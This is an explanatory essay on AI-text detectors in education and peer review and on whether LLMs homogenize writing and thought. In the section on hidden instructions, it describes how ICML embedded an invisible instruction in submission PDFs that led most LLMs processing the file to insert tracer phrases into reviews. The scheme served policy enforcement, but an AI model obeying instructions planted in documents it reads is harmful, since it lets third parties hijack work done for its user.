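Mosteller and Wallace's rule gives the same result. A flag from the 1% detector multiplies the odds that an essay is machine-written by 0.90/0.01, or 90. For a teacher who scans a whole class, a flag raises those odds from 1:9 to 10:1. The odds before and after the flag are higher if the teacher already had a reason to doubt the essay, such as a citation of a book that doesn't exist.

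The true share of AI-written work is uncertain because estimates usually come from detectors. Turnitin reported that 53.6% of the Australian university work it processed between October 2025 and April 2026 contained some AI text, and that 10% was more than 80% AI-written (Jha, 2026, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*). The correction that Holzwarth and colleagues applied to marker words also works here. If a detector flags 10% of essays and catches 90% of the AI-written ones, the true share is about 10% if the false-positive rate is 1%, but 7% if it is 4%.

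### Universities that dropped the tool and universities that kept it

Vanderbilt University in Tennessee announced in August 2023 that it was disabling Turnitin's AI detector, four months after the detector's launch. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so the company's stated false-positive rate of 1% would have meant about 750 wrong flags, according to Vanderbilt's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023). That is a fair estimate for 2022, when students had almost no access to ChatGPT, but it doesn't show what share of flags would be wrong in a later year. Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin had given less than a day's notice of the feature and didn't explain how it worked.

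Baylor University in Texas let its access lapse at the end of that year, citing doubts about accuracy (*Turnitin AI Expiration*). Other institutions kept the tool and warned staff about it. SUNY New Paltz in New York supports Turnitin's detector but tells teachers that no such tool is perfectly accurate (*Faculty*). The University of Kansas describes the score as "information, not an indictment" (*Why you should use caution with AI detectors*). In Australia, at least a dozen universities were using detection software in October 2025, and there was no national approach (Bergin, 2025, *Over a dozen unis are using AI to catch AI*, ABC News).

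### What happened to accused students

Such a warning can fail in practice, as it did at Australian Catholic University. The university recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). A deputy vice-chancellor called the figures "substantially overstated" and said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, including any that rested on Turnitin's detector alone. Other documents indicate that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Both accounts can be true if staff opened cases based on a score and investigators dismissed them months later.

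One nursing student waited six months for Australian Catholic University (ACU) to clear her of using AI, and her transcript read "results withheld" while she applied for graduate jobs. A paramedic student, whose report marked 84% of an essay as AI-written, submitted dozens of pages of evidence in response. ACU's integrity officers had asked some students for their internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

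If the reported figures of 6,000 allegations and a quarter dismissed are both right, ACU dismissed about 1,500. This isn't the detector's error rate, because some referrals had nothing to do with AI, a dismissal can mean thin evidence against a student who did cheat, and the reports don't say how many essays ACU scanned. Press cases are also a skewed sample, because students whom a detector caught correctly have little reason to call a reporter. These cases do document who had to prove what, how long the process took, and how staff interpreted the detector's score. The 84% was the share of the essay that the software classed as AI-written, not the probability that the student cheated.

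Courts document such disputes better, though they rarely decide who wrote the essay. In November 2024 a professor at Adelphi University in New York gave a zero to an essay by Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, after Turnitin returned an AI score of 100%. Newby denied using AI. In his written objections he cited two other detectors, run by his parents, that put the chance of AI use at 0%. Adelphi ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and refused his appeal.

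On January 28, 2026, a New York trial court annulled Adelphi's finding against Newby and ordered the university to clear his record (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber, 2026). The judge's reasons were that the professor had later sent Newby an email that undermined the accusation, that Adelphi had ignored the results from the other two detectors and denied Newby an adviser, and that the official who issued the finding also handled the appeal. The court didn't rule on whether the detector was right, so a university that had followed its own rules might have won with the same score.

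### The 21% of conference reviews

Anyone can download the reviews of papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In November 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that Pangram's detector classed 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a control, the company ran the detector on human-written reviews from ICLR 2022, and it classed none of them as fully AI-generated.

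That control covers people who wrote alone. ICLR allowed reviewers to use a model for spelling and grammar, and such reviews are harder to classify. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier and had several models produce versions with different amounts of human input. On the harder part of their collection, Pangram gave these results:

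| How the review came about | Pangram's verdict "AI" (%) |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.0 |
| Person, then a model polished the grammar and flow | 3.1 |
| Model expanded a person's main points | 92.6 |
| Model alone, basic prompt | 97.0 |
| Model alone, elaborate prompt | 99.3 |

The polished reviews came from careful prompts that told the model to preserve the content. When a reviewer attached the paper or left out that instruction, the model often added its own points, and Pangram classed about 20% of such reviews as AI.

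Errors that barely change an estimate for a whole collection of reviews can do serious harm when a detector is used to judge individual reviewers. Suppose 20,000 of the 76,139 reviews ICLR received were human reviews with permitted polishing. At a 3.1% error rate, the detector would wrongly class 620 of them as AI-generated. Removing those would lower the estimated share of AI-generated reviews only from 20.9% to 20.1%. But if ICLR had punished everyone whose review was flagged, it would also have punished the writers of those 620 reviews, because the detector's results don't distinguish them from the rest.

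The weaker point of the 21% figure is its label, "fully AI-generated." If a reviewer read the paper, noted five objections and had a model write them up, the review would almost always be put in that group. Saha and colleagues conclude that the figure probably includes many reviews of mixed authorship. It is a reasonable estimate of the share of reviews worded mostly by a model, but a poor estimate of how many reviewers let a model judge the paper.

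The day after the scan, ICLR (2025) said it would use detectors only to decide which papers and reviews to look at, and would act only on concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references. It later reported that it had run two detectors on every review and told the area chairs, the senior researchers who supervise reviewers, which reviews both had classed as entirely generated. The chairs treated this as one sign of low quality, like extreme brevity. Requiring two detectors to agree should reduce false positives, as Copyleaks' unanimity rule reduced wrong attributions.

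### Hidden instructions in the papers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) avoided text detectors in 2026. One of its two rules for reviewers banned LLMs, and the other allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review. No reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive rule had to follow the ban.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ICML organizers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, where a human reader wouldn't see it. The instruction told any LLM that processed the file to include two particular phrases in the review. The organizers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion. The check caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who were under a ban on LLM use, and a person inspected each review. ICML then rejected 497 papers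 linked to 398 of those reviewers.

The organizers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. A text detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would wrongly flag at least one of 10,000 independent human reviews about 63% of the time. The phrases are strong evidence because they show that someone gave the file to a model. They don't depend on the reviewer's style, so a person who has picked up the models' habits won't be flagged for them.

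Most models obeyed the instruction in more than 80% of trials, but the method catches only careless reviewers, since anyone who knows about it can easily get around it. It also damages trust. When NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, hid similar prompts in 2026, one reviewer, Sören Auer, at first marked a paper for rejection because he thought its authors had planted them. *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) quotes his view that such a trap "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Nihar Shah, who led ICML's scheme and co-wrote the study by Saha and colleagues, says that researchers overwhelmingly supported the scheme.

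### Rejecting papers on a score

The 2026 NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments, rejected some submissions on a detector's score alone. The track required people to write the text and allowed AI only for copy-editing. It used Pangram, a detector that splits a paper into windows and reports the share it classes as AI-written. NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 of the track's submissions (18.4%), 77 of them solely because Pangram flagged at least 90% of their windows. The others had lower scores along with further evidence, such as an author's statement that they hadn't used AI. The chairs asked for proof that another 123 papers had followed the rule.

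The chairs had first tested the detector, Pangram, on 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, and it flagged fewer than half of the windows in each. They also had GPT-5.5 proofread and lightly edit ten human-written passages, and Pangram flagged none. This second test is weak evidence, because a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of such passages would still flag none of the ten about one time in eighteen.

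Long papers give some protection against false flags that short reviews don't. If the detector wrongly flagged 3% of polished windows and the errors were independent, about one in 12 billion 20-window papers would have ten or more windows flagged. If an author's style caused all the windows to be wrongly flagged together, the rate would stay at 3%. Saha and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which case is closer to the truth.

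### Drafts, disclosure, questions and new assignments

The chairs of the NeurIPS track put the burden of proof on authors. To appeal, authors needed an online version history with versions from before and after any AI editing, and an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance. The University of Sydney takes the opposite position. According to its *False flags and broken trust* (2025), the university must prove misconduct on the balance of probabilities, and missing drafts are no evidence of guilt. It adds that common AI tools can generate drafts and revision histories. Drafts are better evidence when an assignment asks for them from the start, because a student who learns of the requirement months later may have innocently deleted them.

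Disclosure rules are easy to adopt but depend on people obeying them. The American Association for Cancer Research scanned submissions to its journals and found probable LLM text in 23% of abstracts and 5% of review reports from 2024. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reports that fewer than a quarter of authors had disclosed AI use, although the publisher required it. Evanko, who works for the association, concludes that journal policies can have limited impact.

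Talking to the student helps only if the questions are about the work. UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, describes a hearing of about five minutes in which the panel's only question was why the writing might have come up as AI-generated. No student can answer that usefully, and the university dropped the allegation a week later. Even good questions test understanding rather than authorship, and nerves may distort the answers. Curtis and White (2026), in *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, describe how hard investigations are on students.

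Changing how students are assessed removes much of the need to know who wrote what. The University of Sydney has never given its teachers a detector. It uses supervised assessments to certify what students have learned. In all other assessments, teachers may not ban AI, but students must say which tools they used and how. The university justifies this partly with a study by Scarfe and colleagues, in which markers at a British university missed 94% of the AI-written exam answers mixed in with students' work. Sydney also claims that machines can't reliably detect AI text. That is too sweeping for the best commercial detectors when they check unedited AI prose, but it is more accurate for the edited and mixed work that students now hand in. Supervised exams are also poorly suited to assessing long research projects.

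Institutions can also punish faults that are wrong whether a person or a language model made them. ICLR ran software that looked for references to nonexistent publications in its 2026 submissions. The software made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so before the conference rejected any paper over a flagged reference, at least three people reviewed it. Anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, and an author can appeal a rejection by producing the paper.

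## Epistemic diversity: the arguments and the evidence

People's writing can become more alike without their thinking getting any worse, so showing that homogenization also harms a society's knowledge takes an argument with several steps. Sourati and colleagues set one out in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026. They start from John Stuart Mill's view that nobody can come near to knowing the whole of a subject without hearing from people of every opinion. They argue that huge numbers of people now write with a few similar models, that this narrows how people express themselves and in turn their perspectives and ways of reasoning, and that groups whose members think alike solve problems less well. Any of these steps could be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence.

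### Years of writing with the same model

The step from shared models to uniform expression has the most evidence behind it. People who write with the same model produce texts that resemble each other more, though the average effect in experiments is small. Those experiments last minutes or days, while people may use a model for decades. To explore the long run, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, built a mathematical model. They treat a writer's style as a list of how often the writer uses each of a set of words and constructions, and assume that every session with an LLM changes it like this:

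new style = (1 − α) × old style + α × [(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × LLM's style]

Here α is how fast the writer adapts and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the writer conforms. Over many sessions the style settles at the mix in square brackets. If two writers conform equally, the difference between their styles shrinks to (1 − λ) times the difference between their preferred styles. Suppose λ is 0.6, one writer prefers to use "upon" three times per thousand words, another prefers never to use it, and the LLM uses it once. The writers end up at 1.8 and 0.6, so the gap between them shrinks from 3 to 1.2.

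Retraining the LLM on its users' texts moves the common style towards theirs but leaves the gap at 1.2. Personalization helps more. If each writer has a separate LLM, and two thirds of what it learns from new text comes from that writer, the gap settles at 2.

Thejaswi and colleagues also ask how far writers would choose to conform. Let *b* be the value a writer places on sounding clear and standard, *c* the value of keeping a personal style, and θ the value of being different from other writers. If everyone has the same values and *b* is more than 2θ, then

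λ that each writer chooses = (*b* − θ) / (*b* − θ + *c*)

λ that is best for the group = (*b* − 2θ) / (*b* − 2θ + *c*)

With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and θ = 1, writers choose 0.67 when 0.5 would be better for everyone. At 0.5, the group would be 2.25 times as diverse, measured by squared differences in style. Writers conform too much because each one considers their own loss of distinctiveness but ignores that they make the others less distinctive too. Doshi and Hauser described the same dilemma for stories. If nobody values being different (θ = 0), the two formulas give the same result and convergence is just useful standardization.

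The formulas assume that writers differ from the LLM in unrelated ways. Nobody has fitted the model to real writers, who also learn from colleagues, editors and books. Thejaswi and colleagues say that the model describes convergence only in style, not in content or reasoning.

### Style can converge while ideas do not

The claim that language models homogenize ideas as well as expression is much harder to support. Sourati's team had models rewrite old texts, and the press release for the study, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), summarizes the result as more similar writing with the same overall meaning. If styles can converge while meaning stays the same, uniform style does not prove uniform thought.

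Rewriting removes information about the writer. People at risk of Alzheimer's disease, for example, may drop words such as "the" and "is" and repeat themselves, and an assistant that tidies their sentences would hide these early signs. Sourati and colleagues count this as a loss for medicine and research, though they grant that it may also protect people from surveillance and discrimination.

Ideas can also converge without leaving a trace in style. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best movies of all time and then writes the whole article without its help. The movies came from ChatGPT, but no detector would flag the article. Researchers therefore have to examine the ideas themselves to test whether models narrow them.

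### Do different models have the same ideas?

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 22 models and 102 people three creativity tests. The tests were to list unusual uses for objects such as a fork, write a chain of up to 20 words in which each suggests the next, and name ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. The short answers help separate ideas from style, since a list of ten nouns leaves little room for phrasing. For the main comparison, they kept seven models, one from each company, so that models from the same company would not inflate the similarity.

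They scored originality by the distance in meaning between an answer and its starting point, or among the answer's own words. They measured variability by turning each participant's answers into an embedding and taking 1 minus the cosine similarity between participants, so a higher number means the answers differ more.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variability, models | Variability, people |
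|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

A single answer from a model was about as original as a person's, but the models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's were. Phrasing may explain part of this gap in the first test. When Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses, the gap halved, from 0.28 to 0.14. The other two tests have a fixed format, which leaves less room for phrasing to differ.

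Telling the models to be bold and original, and promising $200 for the top score, raised their variability on the first test from 0.459 to 0.576, closing about two fifths of the gap. Wenger and Kenett call the effect slight. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, notes that the tests cover only verbal tasks and commercial models, so base models might behave differently.

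A likely cause is that the companies train their models in similar ways. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to overlapping web text, the shared objective of predicting the next token, and similar later training.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) makes a stronger claim about longer answers. In its best-known example, 25 models each answered "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times, and the answers reportedly formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and reanalyzed answers from 43 of the original study's models. They found one dominant idea and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original ones, while weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the original ones. Time was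 also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

Schaeffer and colleagues' more general objection is to the baseline in *Artificial Hivemind*. The paper treats two answers as convergent if their similarity is above 0.8, and 61.2% of pairs were, even with a setting meant to increase variety. It compared these with pairs of answers to different questions, which have a typical similarity of only 0.11 because they share no topic. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and between 20% and 32% of those pairs were also above 0.8. The answers still converge on this stricter test, but they passed the threshold only two to three times as often as expected, rather than the more than a thousand times suggested by the original comparison.

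Neither study has a human comparison. "Time is a river" is a very old metaphor, so the models may only be copying a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from crowd workers but gave up on them as a baseline because they suspected that most came from an LLM. Wenger and Kenett's comparison is stronger because they checked their participants against people who took the same tests in person, mostly before LLMs were in wide use.

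### Are models becoming more alike?

If the similarity came from immature technology, it should be shrinking. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) asked 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 for uses of ten objects and for answers to 100 open-ended requests from real users. They grouped the models into nine release periods and measured the distance between answers from different companies' models within each period.

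The average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest for the object test, and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the users' requests. Some companies have released far more models than others, so Patel and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time drawing one model per company at random in each period. The trend was downward in every repetition.

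The decline on real requests is small and may partly reflect convergence in length or layout, since embeddings respond to these as well as to substance. Each model also answered each request only once. The fall is larger on the test that asks for unexpected ideas, where one would most expect models to differ. People scored 0.738 on a similar test in Wenger and Kenett's study, which used the same embedding program, so the models seem to be moving further from human variety.

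Better prompts help up to a point. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, asking a model to write as a poet known for startling images cut the share of classifiable answers with the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. In *IDEAFix* (2026), prompts likewise made single ideas more novel, but the models as a group still proposed similar solutions, mostly digital and technological.

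### Separable by style, alike in ideas

These findings are compatible with the success of classifiers that recognize which model wrote a text more than 97% of the time, because a classifier can add up many tiny differences, while a reader looking for a new idea needs one large difference. Suppose two models both compare time to a river in 85% of their answers. Someone who asks both will usually get the same metaphor twice. The models may also differ slightly in how often they use "the", start a list or join clauses with "and". If thirty such habits each favor one model by only 1.2 to 1, and they are independent, together they favor it by about 237 to 1.

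On the object test, five Llama models had a variability of 0.441 and models from different companies had 0.445, so switching to another company's model added almost no variety. *Artificial Hivemind* also pooled 1,250 answers to each question and found that about eight different models had written the 50 most similar ones. That number would be one if the models' answers never overlapped and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Models therefore do differ in content, which helps to explain why a fingerprint partly survives paraphrase, but these differences are much weaker than their differences in wording.

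### When a suggestion changes an opinion

People may ignore the ideas a model suggests, so similarity among models doesn't by itself make people think alike. Some experiments have tested whether models influence opinions. Sourati and colleagues describe one in which researchers set a writing assistant to favor or oppose social media. Participants who wrote with it tended to argue for the position it was set to favor, and a later survey found that their own opinions had shifted the same way.

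The shift can last. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily on a *Nature* feature, describes an experiment in which covertly slanted suggestions still affected people's views weeks later, on subjects including the death penalty. Mor Naaman, who also worked on the autocomplete study of Indian and American writers, calls this a hijacking of thought. The report gives no effect sizes.

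This is evidence about belief, which studies of style can't provide. It shows that an assistant can push people's opinions in a chosen direction, but the researchers chose opposite directions for different people. Opinions would converge only if the models people actually use leaned the same way on the same questions.

There is some evidence that language models' opinions vary less than people's. Researchers gave GPT-3.5 a survey of values and a questionnaire on morality 1,000 times, with a setting that increases randomness. Its answers varied far less than those of people from different cultures, and were closest to those from rich, Western, educated societies. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and answering a survey is different from making a suggestion in the middle of an essay. Together, the two kinds of study make a convergence of opinion plausible, but neither measured it.

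### Why variety helps a group

Suppose *n* people guess a number whose true value is *T*. Let *x*ᵢ be each guess and *c* the average of all the guesses, which is the crowd's answer. Then

(*c* − *T*)² = (1/*n*) × Σ (*x*ᵢ − *T*)² − (1/*n*) × Σ (*x*ᵢ − *c*)²

The squared error of a crowd's average guess always equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses. Each person's error is the crowd's error plus the difference between that person's guess and the average. When these sums are squared and averaged, the cross terms cancel because the differences from the average add up to zero.

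Here are four crowds guessing a true value of 100:

| Guesses | Average individual squared error | Variance of the guesses | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 110, 130 | 466.7 | 422.2 | 44.4 |
| 120, 122, 124 | 486.7 | 2.7 | 484.0 |
| 112, 113, 114 | 169.7 | 0.7 | 169.0 |
| 104, 105, 106 | 25.7 | 0.7 | 25.0 |

Individuals in the top two rows are about equally wrong, but the varied crowd's guesses fall on both sides of 100, so their errors largely cancel. The crowd that guessed 112, 113 and 114 might be people who had all consulted the same model. Each of them is much closer to the truth than the typical member of the varied crowd, but the squared error of their joint answer is almost four times the varied crowd's.

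The bottom row shows that a crowd copying the model beats the varied crowd if the model is accurate enough, which in this example means within about 6.7 of the truth. Losing variety hurts a group only when it adds more error than the gain in individual accuracy removes, so we can't tell from the identity whether a particular use of AI does harm. The identity also applies only to numerical estimates that somebody averages, which leaves out most decisions.

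Sourati and colleagues cite Hong and Page for the claim that, in problem solving generally, groups whose members reason differently consistently outperform groups of the ablest individuals. In their title, Hong and Page write only that such groups "can" do so, and their result comes from a mathematical model and simulated problem solvers. Sourati and colleagues also report that models give uniform, idealized answers in tasks where human crowds succeed because their guesses vary. In another study they cite, step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o four times slower to learn how to sort vehicles when a few broke the general rule. These findings show weaknesses in models, but showing that shared models weaken human judgment would require comparing the decisions of groups who use them with those of groups who don't.

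### Knowledge collapse

Similar answers from models matter more if people come to learn about the world mainly through them. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that homogenized output isn't a problem in itself, but becomes one when a few LLMs distribute much of what a society reads and so influence which subjects people think about.

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates how AI use could narrow public knowledge. The model represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose between paying for a sample from the whole curve, paying less for an AI sample, and doing nothing. AI samples come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge.

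People receive larger rewards for samples that bring public knowledge closer to the true curve, so neglected knowledge becomes more valuable. They also learn from the previous round which kind of sample was rewarded most. This gives them a reason to resist the narrowing. Every ten rounds, however, a new generation assumes that the public curve covers all knowledge and searches only within its range.

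Peterson measures the distance between the public curve *p* and the true curve *q* with

distance = (1/√2) × √(∫ (√*p*(*x*) − √*q*(*x*))² d*x*)

which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that don't overlap. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were 50% cheaper. Peterson says that public knowledge at the 50% discount is 3.2 times as far from the truth as with no discount, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09.

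In Peterson's simulation, public knowledge collapses only when the model includes successive generations. Without them, it loses part of its tails and then stays stable. The collapse also depends on how much AI leaves out. Cutting a normal distribution at 0.75 standard deviations from the mean removes about 45% of it, while cutting at two removes less than 5%, and the simulation shows minimal effect at two. The narrowing is also smaller when people learn quickly what each kind of sample is worth.

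Peterson calls the curve a metaphor and doesn't estimate where the cut lies for real models. As an example of a missing tail, he had two small models list twenty languages 100 times each. Italian, with about 68 million speakers, came up 508 times, while sign languages, which about 72 million people use, came up once.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* describes another way knowledge can collapse, in which people put less effort into learning. Good decisions need both general knowledge that a community shares and specific knowledge of one's own situation. People who work something out for themselves gain the specific knowledge and add a little to the shared knowledge. When an AI agent supplies the specific advice, they no longer do that work, and the shared knowledge stops growing.

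According to *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), the collapse in that model depends on how much people reduce their effort when AI helps, which the model's creators don't measure. The model also assumes that AI can't create general knowledge, an assumption that is becoming hard to defend. Arwin de Rooij, a researcher on the pooled analysis of 19 studies, notes in the *Nature* feature that AI can lead people towards algorithms and game strategies nobody had imagined.

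People can also notice when a copied answer fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people learn for themselves, from one another or from an AI that tracks the population's average. Copying saves each person effort but leaves the population no better off. The loss disappears when people who find that a copied answer doesn't work then learn for themselves. In both this simulation and Peterson's, the outcome depends heavily on whether people check.

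### Science and the use of a common language

Narrowing would do the most obvious damage in science, and there are signs of it there. The *Nature* feature, as Science and Technology Daily reports it, cites a study of more than 400,000 papers in the Web of Science database. After ChatGPT's release, authors published more papers each, and the papers became more alike in both content and style. Word counts can't capture the similarity in content, which fits Liang's finding that abstracts with more LLM text tend to be more similar to their nearest neighbors. The change over time could have other causes, though. Researchers may have crowded into a few fashionable subjects, including AI, whether or not they wrote with LLMs.

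Some of the convergence in style comes from authors who previously wrote in less standard English, and in their case more uniform prose can widen the range of ideas. Suppose reviewers reject a chemist's paper because they find its English hard to follow. If a model fixes the language, the paper reads more like all the others, but the field gains a result it would have lost. In the identity above, this adds a guess to the crowd. Sourati and colleagues accept a version of this point, since a standard language can reduce bias against people who speak other dialects. The gain is smaller if the model also replaces what the author had to say, as when autocomplete turned an account of Diwali into generic festivities. It is an open question whether more voices gain entry than become less distinct.

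### Older conventions and wider reading

Schools, dictionaries and journals were teaching people to write alike long before AI. Sourati and colleagues concede that too much diversity makes it harder to communicate and coordinate. Fears about new media are also old. Plato recorded the worry that writing would weaken memory, and Peterson cites a twelfth-century Chinese scholar, Yeh Meng-te, who blamed printed books for a decline in scholarship.

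Sourati and colleagues reply that earlier technologies stored or spread knowledge, which people then had to absorb and adapt, each in their own way. An LLM produces the finished reasoning, and the same few models do this for hundreds of millions of people. This difference is real but partly one of degree. *RAG Collapse* points out that writers who all rely on Google's top results also narrow what they write about, and that AI makes it cheaper to produce such articles in bulk.

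Cultures may also resist homogenization. Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist quoted in Science and Technology Daily, observes that globalization has reduced the number of languages while new small-scale cultures keep appearing. The newspaper concludes that people's wish to be distinctive makes cultures resilient to uniformity. But in Mezeklieva's experiment, people who tried to avoid the LLM style used a shrinking vocabulary, which is a reason to doubt that this wish will be enough.

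The comparison also depends on what people would read without AI. Someone whose friends and newspapers all agree may encounter more opinions in one conversation with a chatbot than in a year of ordinary reading. In the preprint of their article, Sourati and colleagues accept that a model can simulate more perspectives than any one person holds, though perhaps fewer than a real group does. Each person's range of views could therefore widen while the range across society shrinks.

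The simulated perspectives can also be inaccurate. When one model was asked what a person with impaired vision thinks about immigration, its answer began with regret at not being able to see the details of the US-Mexican border. Having several models debate a question produces broader and more balanced arguments, but Sourati and colleagues say it remains unclear whether such methods capture the range of views people hold.
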